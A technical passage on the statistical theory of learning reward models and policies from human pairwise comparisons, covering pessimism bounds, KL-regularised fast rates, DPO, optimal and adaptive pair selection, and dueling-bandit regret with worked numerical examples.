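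Theorem 3.10 shows that no rule can improve on Λ√(d/n) by more than a constant factor across all problems with coverage factor at most Λ. Its proof uses d/3 prompts with three responses each. One response has zero features and appears in every comparison. A share 1 − 2/Λ² of the comparisons pair it with a response of fixed quality. The rest pair it with a response that is either slightly better or slightly worse than the one of fixed quality. At Λ = 10, only 2 percent of the labels concern this uncertain response. If its quality differs from the fixed quality by about Λ√(d/n), those labels are too few to determine whether it is better or worse, and any rule chooses wrongly on a constant share of prompts.

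The upper and lower bounds agree in d, n and Λ, but the upper bound is larger by a factor of κ. The lower-bound construction also needs more data than the theorem states. The printed proof keeps the weights within length 1 by holding the difference in quality below 1/(6d). Since this difference is about Λ√(d/n), n must be at least of order Λ²d³, but the theorem only requires n to be above a constant times dΛ². Allowing longer weights relaxes the stricter condition.

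### The reference vector

Earlier work on pessimism had no v because it assumed the learner observes rewards directly. With comparisons, the learner sees only differences in reward, and Zhu and colleagues give a two-response example of the problem this causes. Response b has features (1, 1) and response c has features (1, 0). Every comparison of the two has the feature difference (0, 1), so Σ has variance 1 in the second direction and 0 in the first. With v = 0, the coverage factor of b is √(1/λ + 1/(1 + λ)), which is about 100 at λ = 0.0001 and grows without limit as λ goes to zero. Setting v = φ(c) leaves only the difference (0, 1), so the factor is at most 1.

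The first feature is the same for both responses, so its weight cannot affect the choice, and penalizing uncertainty about that weight serves no purpose. Subtracting v removes this penalty. Zhu and colleagues recommend the most common feature vector in the data as v. When prompts differ, a natural choice is the average feature vector of a reference policy's responses, because anything that depends only on the prompt then cancels.

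Subtracting v doesn't change the order of the plain scores, but it can change the pessimistic choice because the penalty grows with the distance from v. If v is the feature vector of an available response, that response has a pessimistic score of zero. The rule then chooses a response whose pessimistic score is at least zero, so with high probability the chosen response is at least as good as that one. A team that takes v from its current model's responses gets a guarantee against making the model worse.

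### Why a divergence penalty makes the loss second-order

In language-model training, developers usually maximise the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained policy π and a reference policy π_ref, typically the model before RLHF. For one prompt, the objective is

J(π) = Σ_a π(a)r*(a) − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

Many papers write η for 1/β, so a large η means a weak penalty. The maximiser is π*(a) = π_ref(a)·e^{r*(a)/β}/Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for r*(a) and substituting it into J gives

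J(π) = β log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

So the loss of any policy π, measured by J, is exactly β·KL(π‖π*). *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) uses the same identity for sequences of actions.

Now suppose that training uses a fitted reward r̂ = r* + e, where e(a) is the error at response a, and reaches the maximiser π̂ for that reward. Let π_t be the maximiser for the reward r* + t·e, so that π_t moves from π* to π̂ as t goes from 0 to 1. Writing the divergence as an integral along this path gives

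loss = (1/β) ∫₀¹ t·Var_{π_t}(e) dt,

where Var_{π_t}(e) is the variance of the error over responses drawn from π_t. If e is small compared with β, all the π_t are close to π*, and the loss is about Var_{π*}(e)/(2β). It has no term proportional to e. An error in the reward shifts the policy by an amount proportional to e/β, but J is flat at its maximum, so a small shift loses only its square. An error that is equal for all responses has no variance and loses nothing, which suits comparisons, since they leave that constant undetermined.

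Suppose the reference policy produces two responses equally often, the true gap between their rewards is 0.1, and β = 0.1. The best policy chooses the better response 73 percent of the time. If the model estimates the gap as 0.05, the resulting policy chooses it 62 percent of the time and loses 0.0028. If the model estimates the gap as 0.09, those figures are 71 percent and 0.0001. Reducing the error in the gap to a fifth therefore reduces the loss to about a twenty-eighth.

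Since the squared data-weighted error is of order d/n, the loss under the penalty is of order d/(βn), provided that the data cover the responses the policy produces. This is smaller than √(d/n) when n is above d/β², which is 6,400 for d = 64 and β = 0.1.

| Comparisons n | √(d/n) | d/(βn) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 6,400 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.025 | 0.0064 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.008 | 0.00064 |

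These values leave out constants, κ and coverage. Below the crossing point, the penalty gives no better rate than √(d/n). Above it, halving the loss takes twice as many comparisons instead of four times as many.

An argument that Liu uses for lower bounds shows that both parts of this curve are unavoidable. Suppose the reward gap between two equally likely responses is either D or −D. Any policy's losses in the two cases add up to at least 2β·log cosh(D/(2β)). This bound is close to D when D is much larger than β, and close to D²/(4β) when D is much smaller. With n comparisons, no method can reliably tell the two cases apart if D is about 1/√n. The loss must then be of order 1/√n while 1/√n is above β, and of order 1/(βn) once 1/√n falls below β.

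The faster rate applies to loss measured against the best policy under the penalty, and that policy itself gives up some reward. Its average reward can fall short of the best response's reward by up to β·log(1/π_ref(a*)). If the reference policy produces the best response once in a thousand times and β is 0.1, this limit is 0.69 on a reward scale of length 1. A team that wants to come within ε of the best response could lower β to about ε/7, but d/(βn) is then below ε only when n exceeds 7d/ε², so the required n again grows as 1/ε². Liu makes the same point about using a penalty only to approximate the unpenalised optimum.

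A very strong penalty makes the loss small without any data. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the reference policy loses at most 1/(8β), which is 0.0125 at β = 10. The faster rate is therefore most useful when β is small enough for the reward to matter and n is well above d/β².

### How much coverage the faster rate needs

Coverage is still necessary with the penalty. In the four-response example with a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, a misleading label leads the learned policy to put almost all of its probability on a₁ and a₂. The loss is then about 1.0, the same as when picking the response with the highest score, and it does not shrink as n grows. Even at β = 1, the loss is 0.6. The error e is 2.36 at a₁ and a₂ and near zero at a₃ and a₄, so its variance stays large.

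If annotators compare pairs drawn independently from the reference policy, the data-weighted error controls Var_{π_ref}(e), but the loss depends on the variance under the policies π_t. With rewards between 0 and 1, π_t can make a response up to e^(1/β) times as likely as π_ref does. This gives the simple bound

loss ≤ e^(1/β)·‖Δ‖²_Σ/(4β).

At β = 0.1, the exponential factor is about 22,000. With 64 features and a million comparisons, the data-weighted error is at most κ√(d/(4n)) = 0.02, but this bound on the loss is still 23. Researchers working on the faster rate mostly try to replace the exponential factor with a weaker requirement.

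Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, proved the first rate of this kind for the penalised problem. They allow a general class of reward functions and treat both ratings and comparisons. Their coverage coefficient D² is the largest squared difference between two candidate rewards at any response, divided by the average squared difference under the reference policy. For a linear reward, D² is at most the largest value of φᵀΣ⁻¹φ, with Σ here the covariance of the features themselves, and a well-chosen reference policy makes it of order d. Their sample requirement for a loss of ε, written with β, is

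n of order max(D²/β², 1/(βε)) · log N,

where N is the number of reward functions needed to approximate the class. The first term is the number of samples that brings the error at every response below about β. After that, all the policies π_t stay within a constant factor of π*, and no exponential appears. However, for linear rewards log N is itself about d, so with D² = d the first term is about d²/β². For d = 64 and β = 0.1 that is 410,000 samples, far more than the 6,400 at which the two formulas cross. The algorithm also collects its data in two stages, so the result does not fully apply to a team with a fixed dataset.

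Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, treat fixed comparisons and use the fitted reward as it is, with no pessimism. They assume a finite class of N reward functions that contains the true one, and data that cover pairs drawn from the reference policy. With a coverage ratio C, which is 1 if the data come from that policy, their theorem for the Bradley-Terry model requires

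n ≥ (6/β)·e^(2/β + 1)·C·log(N/δ)/ε.

This requirement grows more slowly as ε shrinks, but its factor of (6/β)·e^(2/β + 1) is about 8 × 10¹⁰ at β = 0.1. A loss of 0.01 at 95 percent confidence would then take more than 20 trillion comparisons, whatever the size of the class. The paper's introduction gives the requirement as O(ε⁻¹), which is correct for fixed β but leaves out this factor. The paper's simulations found that greedy sampling converged similarly to methods that add an exploration bonus, with slightly higher regret. The simulations used β = 1 and let the learner collect comparisons during training, so they don't test the exponential factor at small β or the theorem for fixed data.

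Adding pessimism removes the exponential factor. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) combines the penalty with a lower confidence bound on the reward. It requires the data to cover only the optimal penalised policy, shows that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the amount of data needed to be of order 1/ε, and extends the result to comparisons. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) sharpens the result for the tabular case, where each of S prompts has A possible responses with unrelated rewards. It uses noisy ratings instead of comparisons. For each response, the algorithm averages the ratings, subtracts a margin that shrinks with more ratings, and uses the result as the reward in the formula for the penalised optimum.

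If no response is more than C times as likely under π* as under the reference policy, the loss is of order

SAC/(βn) for n above SAC/β², and √(SAC/n) for smaller n.

Lower bounds match both rates up to logarithms. If SAC = 64, as with eight prompts, eight responses per prompt and C = 1, the two rates again cross at 6,400. But C can reach e^(1/β) if the reference policy rarely produces the best response, so the exponential disappears only when the reference policy is already reasonably good.

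*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) describes the same pattern in earlier work. Coverage of the optimal policy is enough for the faster rate when the method uses pessimism; otherwise, the rate requires either coverage of all policies or a factor exponential in 1/β. The paper extends the result with pessimism to a penalty with the two distributions swapped, KL(π_ref‖π).

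*When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) studies greedy sampling when the learner instead collects data as it goes. It shows that regret over n rounds is at most of order (1/β)·e^(2/β)·log n·log(Nn/δ), for both ratings and Bradley-Terry comparisons. Earlier regret bounds also included the eluder dimension, a measure of a function class's complexity that can be very large. The new bound avoids the eluder dimension but keeps the exponential factor. At β = 0.1, (1/β)·e^(2/β) is about 5 billion, so the bound guarantees a small average loss only after many billions of rounds.

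Wang and colleagues tested the effect of β in a small simulation with ratings, three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions. They ran 5,000 rounds with ten random seeds for each of ten values of β between 2 and 0.0005. Greedy sampling had much lower regret than the method with an exploration bonus under strong and moderate penalties, but higher regret when the penalty was weak. This pattern agrees with the theory, though the problem is far too small to show how the bounds scale.

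Liu proves sharp rates for sequences of actions. His setting is also tabular, but the rewards are known and the learner estimates how actions change the state. The result therefore confirms the mechanism but does not bound the error of a reward model. With n samples for every combination of state and action and an effective sequence length H, the loss is of order √(H³/n) for small n and H³/(βn) for large n. In simulations with H = 40 and four values of β, the worst-case loss fell as 1/√n and then as 1/n, and it stayed within a factor of 3.6 of the smaller of these two expressions for n between 100 and 30 million.

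| Work | Rewards and data | Coverage assumed | Loss, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | General class; ratings or comparisons in two stages | Reference policy covers all differences between candidate rewards | log N/(βn), once n exceeds D² log N/β² |
| Wu and colleagues | General finite class; fixed comparisons | Data cover pairs from the reference policy, ratio C | e^(2/β)·C·log N/(βn) |
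| Ji and colleagues | Tabular; fixed ratings | Reference policy covers the penalised optimum, ratio C | Smaller of √(SAC/n) and SAC/(βn) |
| Wang and colleagues | General finite class; ratings or comparisons collected over n rounds | Reference policy gives every response some probability | e^(2/β)·log N/(βn), averaged over rounds |
| Liu | Tabular sequences; known rewards, unknown transitions | n samples for every state and action | Smaller of √(H³/n) and H³/(βn) |

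Changing the penalty can remove the coverage problem. The 2025 paper on f-divergences replaces the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the average of f(π(a)/π_ref(a)) over the reference policy, for a function f whose second derivative is at least α everywhere. It proves a sample requirement of order 1/(αβε) with no coverage term. The curvature of such a penalty is at least αβ when we measure changes in the ratio π/π_ref under the reference policy, which limits the loss to Var_{π_ref}(e)/(2αβ). Data from the reference policy control this variance directly, so the bound needs no coverage term. The Kullback–Leibler divergence corresponds to f(u) = u log u, whose second derivative, 1/u, approaches zero for responses that the new policy makes much more likely.

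For the chi-squared divergence, f(u) = (u − 1)² and α = 2. With 64 features, a million comparisons of pairs from the reference policy, gaps within 1 and β = 0.1, the loss bound is 0.0005, whereas the simple bound for the Kullback–Leibler penalty was 23. The two penalties define different optimal policies, so comparing the bounds is a comparison of how easy the targets are to learn, not how good the resulting policies are.

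### Skipping the reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It relies on the formula for the penalised optimum, which we can solve for the reward:

r(x, a) = β·log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) + β·log Z(x).

The term with Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between their rewards. DPO inserts this difference into the Bradley-Terry model and minimises the usual logistic loss over policies.

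If the policies have the form π(a|x) ∝ π_ref(a|x)·e^(θ·φ(x, a)/β), with the same features and the same limit on θ as the reward model, DPO minimises the same function of θ as reward fitting does. It therefore finds the same θ̂, and the same policy as solving the penalised problem exactly with the fitted reward. The d/(βn) rate, the factor κ and the coverage conditions also apply to DPO. In the four-response example, DPO would also give a₁ and a₂ nearly all of the probability after one misleading label. Without a limit on the weights, that label would push the first weight towards infinity under either method.

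Learning a separate reward model and using DPO differ when the policy and the reward model have different numbers of parameters. Suppose the reward is linear in 64 known features and the policy is a network with 7 billion parameters. With a separate reward model, the labels have to determine only 64 weights. Training the policy then takes many more samples from the network, but the reward model scores them without further human judgements. DPO fits all 7 billion parameters directly to the labels, and a bound that depends on the number of parameters is too loose to be useful at any realistic n. However, if the 64 features cannot express people's preferences, the reward model will have some error regardless of the amount of data, while the larger policy class may contain a better policy.

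With a separate reward model, the team can also change β without refitting the reward, or subtract an uncertainty margin before training the policy. The standard DPO loss fixes β in advance and has no such margin, so its only protection against poorly covered responses is the reference policy. The four-response example shows that this protection can fail.

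## Comparisons chosen by the learner

A team that has not yet collected its labels can choose which pairs to compare, either all in advance or one at a time based on earlier labels. For both cases, papers usually give a rate of d/√n, which is larger than the √(d/n) for a fixed dataset, even though choosing the pairs should help. Most of the difference comes from how the papers measure error.

### Where the extra √d comes from

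Suppose every compared pair has a feature difference of length 1 and the pairs cover all directions evenly. The variances in the d directions then add up to 1, so each is 1/d and Σ = I/d. For a response whose features differ from the reference by a unit vector v, the error Δ = θ̂ − θ* of the weights gives

|Δ·v| ≤ ‖Δ‖ = √d·‖Δ‖_Σ.

If the data-weighted error is √(d/n) for d features and n comparisons, the error at this response can be as large as d/√n. With 64 features and 10,000 comparisons, the data-weighted error is 0.08, but the error at this response can reach 0.64.

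The error is that large only if v points in the same direction as Δ, and the random labels determine the direction of Δ. If the team fixes v before it collects the labels, nothing makes v line up with Δ. In large samples the standard error of the predicted gap at v is at most √(κ·vᵀΣ⁻¹v/n), which is √(κd/n) here. Apart from κ, this is the same rate as for an average pair. The rate d/√n comes from requiring a guarantee that holds for every direction at once, including the one in which the fit turned out worst.

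A guarantee for K directions fixed in advance lies between the guarantee for one direction and the guarantee for all directions. If the errors are approximately normal, the probability that any of the K errors exceeds √(2 log(2K/δ)) standard errors is at most δ, so the largest error is of order √(d·log K/n). The number of directions needed to approximate every unit vector grows exponentially with d, so log K is of order d and the largest error is of order d/√n.

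| Error to be bounded | Rate | d = 64, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over compared pairs | √(d/n) | 0.08 |
| One direction fixed in advance | √(d/n) | 0.08 |
| Largest over 1,000 directions fixed in advance | √(d·log K/n) | 0.21 |
| Largest over all directions | d/√n | 0.64 |

A pool of 100,000 prompts with eight responses each contains 2.8 million pairs. A guarantee for all these pairs at 95 percent confidence allows errors of up to 6.1 standard errors, regardless of the number of features d. A guarantee for all directions, using the same tail inequality as Lemma 3.1, allows up to 9.9 standard errors with 64 features and 66 with 4,096. So the d/√n bound is very pessimistic for a finite pool and many features, as long as the labels do not influence which pairs the team compares.

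### Choosing all pairs in advance

The error bound at an available pair with feature difference b is the data-weighted error times ‖b‖_{Σ⁻¹}. A designer controls Σ through the distribution of comparisons and wants this factor to be small for every b. By the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem of 1960, if the available differences span all d dimensions, the distribution that minimizes the largest factor makes it exactly √d.

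The largest value of bᵀΣ⁻¹b cannot be below d because its average over the compared pairs is d, as noted for the coverage factor. The design that maximises log det Σ reaches this limit. Moving a small share of the comparisons to a pair b changes log det Σ at the rate bᵀΣ⁻¹b − d. At the maximum no such move can increase log det Σ, so bᵀΣ⁻¹b is at most d for every pair.

An optimal design can still save many labels compared with random choice. Suppose 99 percent of the available pairs differ by one unit in one feature, and the other 1 percent differ by one unit in a second feature. Random choice gives the second feature a variance of 0.01 and a factor of 10. An optimal design splits the labels equally between the two kinds of pair, which lowers the factor to √2. Random choice therefore needs 50 times as many comparisons as the optimal design to reach the same error bound on the rare pairs.

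Scheid and colleagues build their method on this theorem. They compute a nearly optimal design with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which repeatedly shifts weight towards the pair that most increases log det Σ. Annotators then label each pair a number of times proportional to its weight, and they fit the reward once. Their proof multiplies the error of the weights by √d, which gives d/√n when n is at least d². It bounds the error of the weights with an inequality for adaptively chosen data, which adds a logarithm that is unnecessary when the design is fixed in advance. With the bound for fixed data, the loss is at most 0.25 · 8 = 2 at 95 percent confidence for 64 features, 10,000 comparisons and gaps within 1. The loss cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only beyond about 40,000 comparisons.

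This design requires all prompts to be available at the start. If prompts arrive one by one in an arbitrary order and the team must pick one pair of responses to each, Scheid and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee that the loss on the worst prompt shrinks to zero, even with two features. For example, if only the last prompt has responses that differ in the second feature, the team has just one label from which to estimate that feature's weight.

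The problem is easier when prompts are drawn at random. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (2021) uses a separate optimal design for the options in each situation (here, each prompt) and finds that this loses a factor of d. For a prompt with design covariance Σ_x, the theorem implies bᵀΣ⁻¹b ≤ d·tr(Σ_xΣ⁻¹) for every available pair. The right side averages d² over prompts, whereas a joint design would achieve d.

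### Choosing pairs for what the labels will reveal

The information in a comparison is p(1 − p)zzᵀ, but the designs above treat every label as equally informative. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) instead looks for pairs with a large feature difference and an uncertain outcome. These two aims conflict because a larger feature difference usually means a larger reward gap, which makes the outcome more certain. With a single feature, the information at a reward gap of t is proportional to t²σ′(t). It peaks at a gap of about 2.4, where annotators choose the better response 92 percent of the time. Selecting pairs by their reward gap requires some estimate of the rewards.

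A further refinement is to learn only what the final policy needs. With the Kullback–Leibler penalty, the loss is approximately ΔᵀCΔ/(2β), where C is the covariance of the features under the optimal policy. Since the covariance of Δ is at most κΣ⁻¹/n in large samples, the average loss is at most about

κ·tr(CΣ⁻¹)/(2βn).

*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) proves upper and lower bounds of this form for policies trained with DPO. Both bounds contain the same trace, so the learner should choose pairs that minimise it.

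Suppose the policy's features have variances 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on up to 1/64², and unit-length pairs are available along each feature. The trace is 104 if the comparisons cover all 64 features equally. It is also 104 if they follow the policy's variances, because lower accuracy on the less important features cancels the accuracy gained on the important ones. The best design makes the variances in Σ proportional to the square roots of those in C, which reduces the trace to 22.5 and the number of comparisons needed to less than a quarter.

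Nobody knows the optimal policy before collecting labels, so Han and colleagues compute C from the reference policy. They prove that the resulting trace is within a constant factor of the best possible, but that factor depends on how far the optimal policy is from the reference. They also leave their other constants unspecified, and the upper bound holds only once n is large enough compared with the number of parameters.

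In simulations that satisfied the assumptions of the analysis, the design based on the reference policy did nearly as well as one based on the true optimum. Uniform sampling needed more labels. Sampling responses in proportion to their probability under the reference policy did poorly, and in the simulation without shared features it barely improved with more labels.

Using film reviews from IMDb, they also fine-tuned GPT-2-large on 175 comparisons, choosing either 175 of 1,000 prompts or one pair from eight responses to each of 175 prompts. Both methods gave a better trade-off between reward and divergence than arbitrary selection. To train Pythia-2.8B, they selected 80,400 or 96,480 of the 160,800 labelled pairs in Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. Judged by GPT-4.1, the resulting models' answers beat the dataset's chosen responses more often than answers from models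 trained on arbitrarily selected pairs did. These experiments support choosing pairs by design, but they measure the quality of the policy, not how the error of a reward model depends on d or n.

### A confidence bound when labels influence the pairs

The fixed-data proof no longer works if earlier labels influence which pairs come next, because it holds the pairs fixed while averaging over labels, and here different labels would have led to different pairs. A bound in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011) requires only that each label's noise has mean zero given everything that happened before it, which is still true here.

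Let z_t be the feature difference in round t, y_t the label and p_t its true probability. Define

S_t = Σ_{s≤t} (y_s − p_s)z_s and V_t = ρI + Σ_{s≤t} z_s z_sᵀ,

where ρ is a positive constant. S_t is the accumulated noise, and V_t is n(Σ + λI) after n rounds if ρ = nλ. For labels of 0 or 1, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ, in every round t,

‖S_t‖_{V_t⁻¹} ≤ ½√(log(det V_t/det(ρI)) + 2 log(1/δ)).

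The bound is called "self-normalised" because the matrix that scales the noise is computed from the same adaptively collected data. One corollary in the paper contains a misprint, giving a product of determinants where there should be a ratio.

For the proof, fix a vector u and consider exp(u·S_t − uᵀ(V_t − ρI)u/8). This quantity starts at 1, and its expected value never rises from one round to the next, because a label's noise multiplied by a number c satisfies E[e^{c(y − p)}] ≤ e^{c²/8}. The worst direction depends on the noise, so no single u is enough. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues average over a Gaussian distribution of u, which turns the expression into

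(det(ρI)/det V_t)^{1/2} · exp(2‖S_t‖²_{V_t⁻¹}).

Its expected value is still at most 1, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. Rearranging gives the bound for one round. Applying the same argument at the first round in which the bound fails extends the bound to all rounds.

The determinant is where the dimension and the first logarithm enter. If every z_t has length at most 1, the eigenvalues of V_n add up to at most dρ + n. Their product is largest when they are equal, so

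log(det V_n/det(ρI)) ≤ d·log(1 + n/(dρ)).

The accumulated noise is therefore of order √(d·log n), compared with √d on the same scale for fixed data. With d = 64, n = 10,000 and ρ = 1, the adaptive bound is 9.1 at 95 percent confidence and the fixed-data bound is 4.9. Letting labels influence the choice of pairs raises the bound as much as dividing the number of comparisons by 3.4. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues cite an example showing that no proof can remove the logarithm in general.

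To get from the noise to the weights, we compare slopes as in the fixed-data proof. With a penalty of (γρ/2)‖θ‖² on the summed loss, where γ = 1/κ, the result is

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_{V_n} ≤ U, with U = κ · (the bound on the noise) + √ρ·B.

### How much uncertainty remains to be met

The uncertainty about a pair before its comparison is U·w_t, where w_t = ‖z_t‖_{V_{t−1}⁻¹}. A learner that often meets pairs with a large w_t can make many mistakes, but each such comparison also reduces later uncertainty. The elliptical-potential lemma limits the total. Adding z_tz_tᵀ to V_{t−1} multiplies its determinant by exactly 1 + w_t², so over n rounds

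det V_n = det(ρI) · (1 + w₁²)(1 + w₂²)…(1 + w_n²).

If ρ is at least 1 and the pairs have length at most 1, no w_t exceeds 1. Then w_t² ≤ 2 log(1 + w_t²), and adding these up gives

Σ w_t² ≤ 2 log(det V_n/det(ρI)) ≤ 2d·log(1 + n/(dρ)).

By Cauchy–Schwarz, the sum of the w_t is at most √(2dn·log(1 + n/(dρ))), which gives the factor √n and the second factor of √(d·log n).

Carpentier, Vernade and Abbasi-Yadkori (2020), in *The Elliptical Potential Lemma Revisited*, prove the lemma another way, by tracking how much each comparison raises the eigenvalues of V. They also report that the logarithm is unavoidable even with one feature, crediting Li and colleagues (2019). A sequence that makes it unavoidable starts with tiny feature differences and lengthens them so that every round is equally uncertain. The sum of the w_t can be smaller on ordinary data. If 10,000 pairs with unit-length feature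 differences cover 64 directions evenly, the sum is about 1,500, while the lemma allows 2,500.

### From uncertainty to regret

In a bandit problem, the learner chooses options and sees feedback only on the ones it chose. In a dueling bandit, the learner chooses two responses a_t and b_t each round and sees which one the annotator prefers. The regret of a round is usually the average of the two responses' losses. Some authors count only the loss of the better response, which is never larger than the average.

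One workable rule chooses the response with the highest fitted score as a_t and the response with the largest optimistic advantage over a_t as b_t. The optimistic advantage is the predicted gap plus U times the pair's uncertainty factor, which is w_t for the chosen pair. The best response a* was also available, and its optimistic advantage over a_t is at least its true one, so the optimistic advantage of b_t is at least the true gap between a* and a_t. The optimistic advantage of b_t exceeds its true advantage by at most 2U·w_t, so b_t falls short of a* by at most 2U·w_t. Since no response has a higher fitted score than a_t, the predicted gap is at most zero. The optimistic advantage of b_t is then at most U·w_t, so a_t falls short of a* by at most U·w_t. The average loss of the two responses is therefore at most 1.5U·w_t.

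Adding up the rounds gives

regret ≤ 1.5 · U · √(2dn·log(1 + n/(dρ))).

U is of order κ√(d·log n) and the last factor is of order √(dn·log n), so the regret is of order κ·d√n·log n. Dividing by n gives d/√n again, multiplied by κ and a logarithm. One √d comes from the error in the estimated weights and the other from the number of directions the learner has to learn about.

*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) reports a bound of κd√n, up to logarithmic factors, for two well-known methods for linear rewards. Saha's 2021 method keeps a set of responses that could still be the best and compares the two whose gap is most uncertain. With high probability, the best response stays in the set, and any other response in the set loses at most 2U times the uncertainty of its gap to the best one. The compared pair's gap is at least that uncertain,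 so the loss is also at most 2U times the uncertainty of that gap. The 2022 method by Bengs and colleagues chooses the first response greedily and then a strong competitor.

For 64 features, 10,000 rounds, gaps within 1 and ρ = 1, U is about 47 and the regret bound is about 180,000. That is 18 per round, although the loss in any round is at most 1. The bound becomes informative only after about 20 million rounds, compared with 40,000 comparisons for the optimal design. The adaptive bound is larger because it includes both logarithms and counts the losses made while learning. Someone who only needs a good reward model at the end doesn't need to count those losses, since annotators can compare two bad responses without harm.

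Waiting for each label before choosing the next pair is also impractical with human annotators. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues show, for bandits with ratings, that the learner can keep its choice until the determinant of V has doubled. This multiplies the main term of the regret bound by only √2, and the argument works for duels too. In the example, the determinant can double at most 467 times, so the team would collect about 21 labels at a time on average. *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, the published version of their work, reports that the smaller confidence sets improved the regret bound by a logarithmic factor and describes the gain in experiments as vast.

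### Whether the extra √d is necessary

It is necessary if the set of responses is rich enough. Suppose there are 2^d responses, one for each way of setting the d features to 1/(2√d) or −1/(2√d). Let each true weight be √(d/n) or −√(d/n), with the signs unknown, and let n be at least d² so that the weight vector has length at most 1. Flipping the sign of one weight changes the gap of any pair by at most 2/√n. By the divergence bound used for fixed data, the divergence between the two signs after n labels is then at most 1/2, however the learner chooses its pairs. The learner therefore gets each sign wrong at least a quarter of the time on average. Each wrong sign adds 1/√n to the loss, so the average loss is at least d/(4√n) in every round and the regret is at least d√n/4.

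For 64 features and 10,000 rounds, this puts the worst-case regret at 1,600 or more. The upper bound of 180,000 is useless because total regret cannot exceed 10,000. Still, together, the two bounds show that regret grows as d√n when κ is fixed. Ben Yahmed and colleagues credit a lower bound of this order for linear dueling bandits to Li and colleagues (2024).

The result changes when there are only K candidates. For bandits with ratings, *Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoff Functions* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2011) proves an upper bound of order √(dn), up to logarithms of K and n, and a lower bound of √(dn). As in the table at the start of this section, the saving arises because K candidates require only K error bounds. An algorithm has to keep the labels that guide its choices separate from those it uses for a given estimate, because otherwise the error bounds for directions fixed in advance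 no longer apply. With K = 2^d, √(dn·log K) is again of order d√n, so the two rates are consistent.

However, the theorem by Chu and colleagues includes a logarithm raised to the power 3/2, a factor of 67 for eight candidates, 10,000 rounds and 95 percent confidence. The corresponding factor in the bound for unlimited responses is √d·log(1 + n/d), which is about 40 for d = 64 features. Ignoring constants, the smaller rate in the theorem by Chu and colleagues therefore gives a smaller bound only when d is larger.

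Regret can also grow much more slowly than √n if one response is clearly the best, beating every other by at least g. Each response's loss is then either zero or at least g, so it is at most its square divided by g. Since the squared losses add up to at most a constant times U²·d·log n, the regret is at most of order κ²d²·log²n/g. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove a sharper version for ratings. This result doesn't help in the lower-bound example, where the best response leads the runner-up by only 1/√n. Language models often produce several nearly equivalent answers, which also makes g tiny.

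### Moving κ out of the leading term

The bound of κd√n assumes that every round yields the least informative label possible. Ben Yahmed and colleagues point out that κ exceeds 22,000 when rewards lie in [−5, 5], because two rewards can then differ by as much as 10. A factor of κ in any 1/√n error bound multiplies the number of comparisons needed to guarantee a given error by κ², which is almost 500 million here.

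Researchers first reduced this factor for logistic bandits, in which the learner picks one option and gets a yes-or-no answer. Bae and Lee (2026), in *Neural Logistic Bandits*, describe the main step, which Faury and colleagues took in 2020. They replaced V by a matrix that weights each observation by its true variance,

H_t = ρI + Σ_{s≤t} σ′(θ*·z_s)z_s z_sᵀ.

A label with little information has a small σ′, but it also has little noise. Unlike in the fixed-data proof, the information and the noise match if we measure both with H, and the error of the weights is then of order √d without κ. This requires a new inequality that accounts for the variance of the noise. The one by Faury and colleagues needs ρ to be of order d.

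Their regret is d√(κn), so the factor of κ has shrunk to √κ, or from 22,000 to about 148. The √κ remains because the elliptical-potential lemma bounds uncertainty measured with V, and uncertainty measured with H can be up to √κ times larger. In 2021, Abeille and colleagues also avoided this conversion and obtained a leading term of d√(n/κ*), where 1/κ* is the slope of the logistic function at the best option. A large κ* lowers their regret because they measure it in the probability of a "yes", which hardly changes when rewards are high.

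Comparisons have an advantage here, because a successful learner ends up comparing the best response with others that are nearly as good. The gap is then close to 0 and the slope of σ is close to its maximum of 1/4. Ben Yahmed and colleagues turn this into a proof. The gap between two compared responses is at most the sum of their losses, so labels can only be uninformative in rounds with a large loss. If ω_t is the uncertainty about the pair in round t, their argument leads to an inequality of the form

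regret ≤ A + b·√regret,

where A is of order d√n and does not contain κ, and b² is proportional to the sum of the ω_t², which does. Solving the inequality gives a regret of at most a constant times A + b². For linear rewards, that is of order 2d√n + κd³, up to logarithms.

The leading term matches the lower bound of order d√n, but with 64 features and κ = 22,000, the second term stays larger for about 2 × 10¹⁵ rounds. Even with gaps within 1, it stays larger for about 110 million rounds. The next table gives the number of rounds after which each formula, divided by n and without its constants and logarithms, falls below the largest possible gap.

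| Largest gap | κ | Rounds needed, κd√n | Rounds needed, 2d√n + κd³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 106,000 | 1.5 million |
| 5 | 150 | 3.7 million | 8 million |
| 10 | 22,000 | 20 billion | 580 million |

For 64 features, the newer formula improves on the older one only when κ is more than about 64 times the largest gap. When the largest gap is 10, it lowers the requirement by a factor of about 34, far less than the factor of κ² one would expect from the leading term alone.

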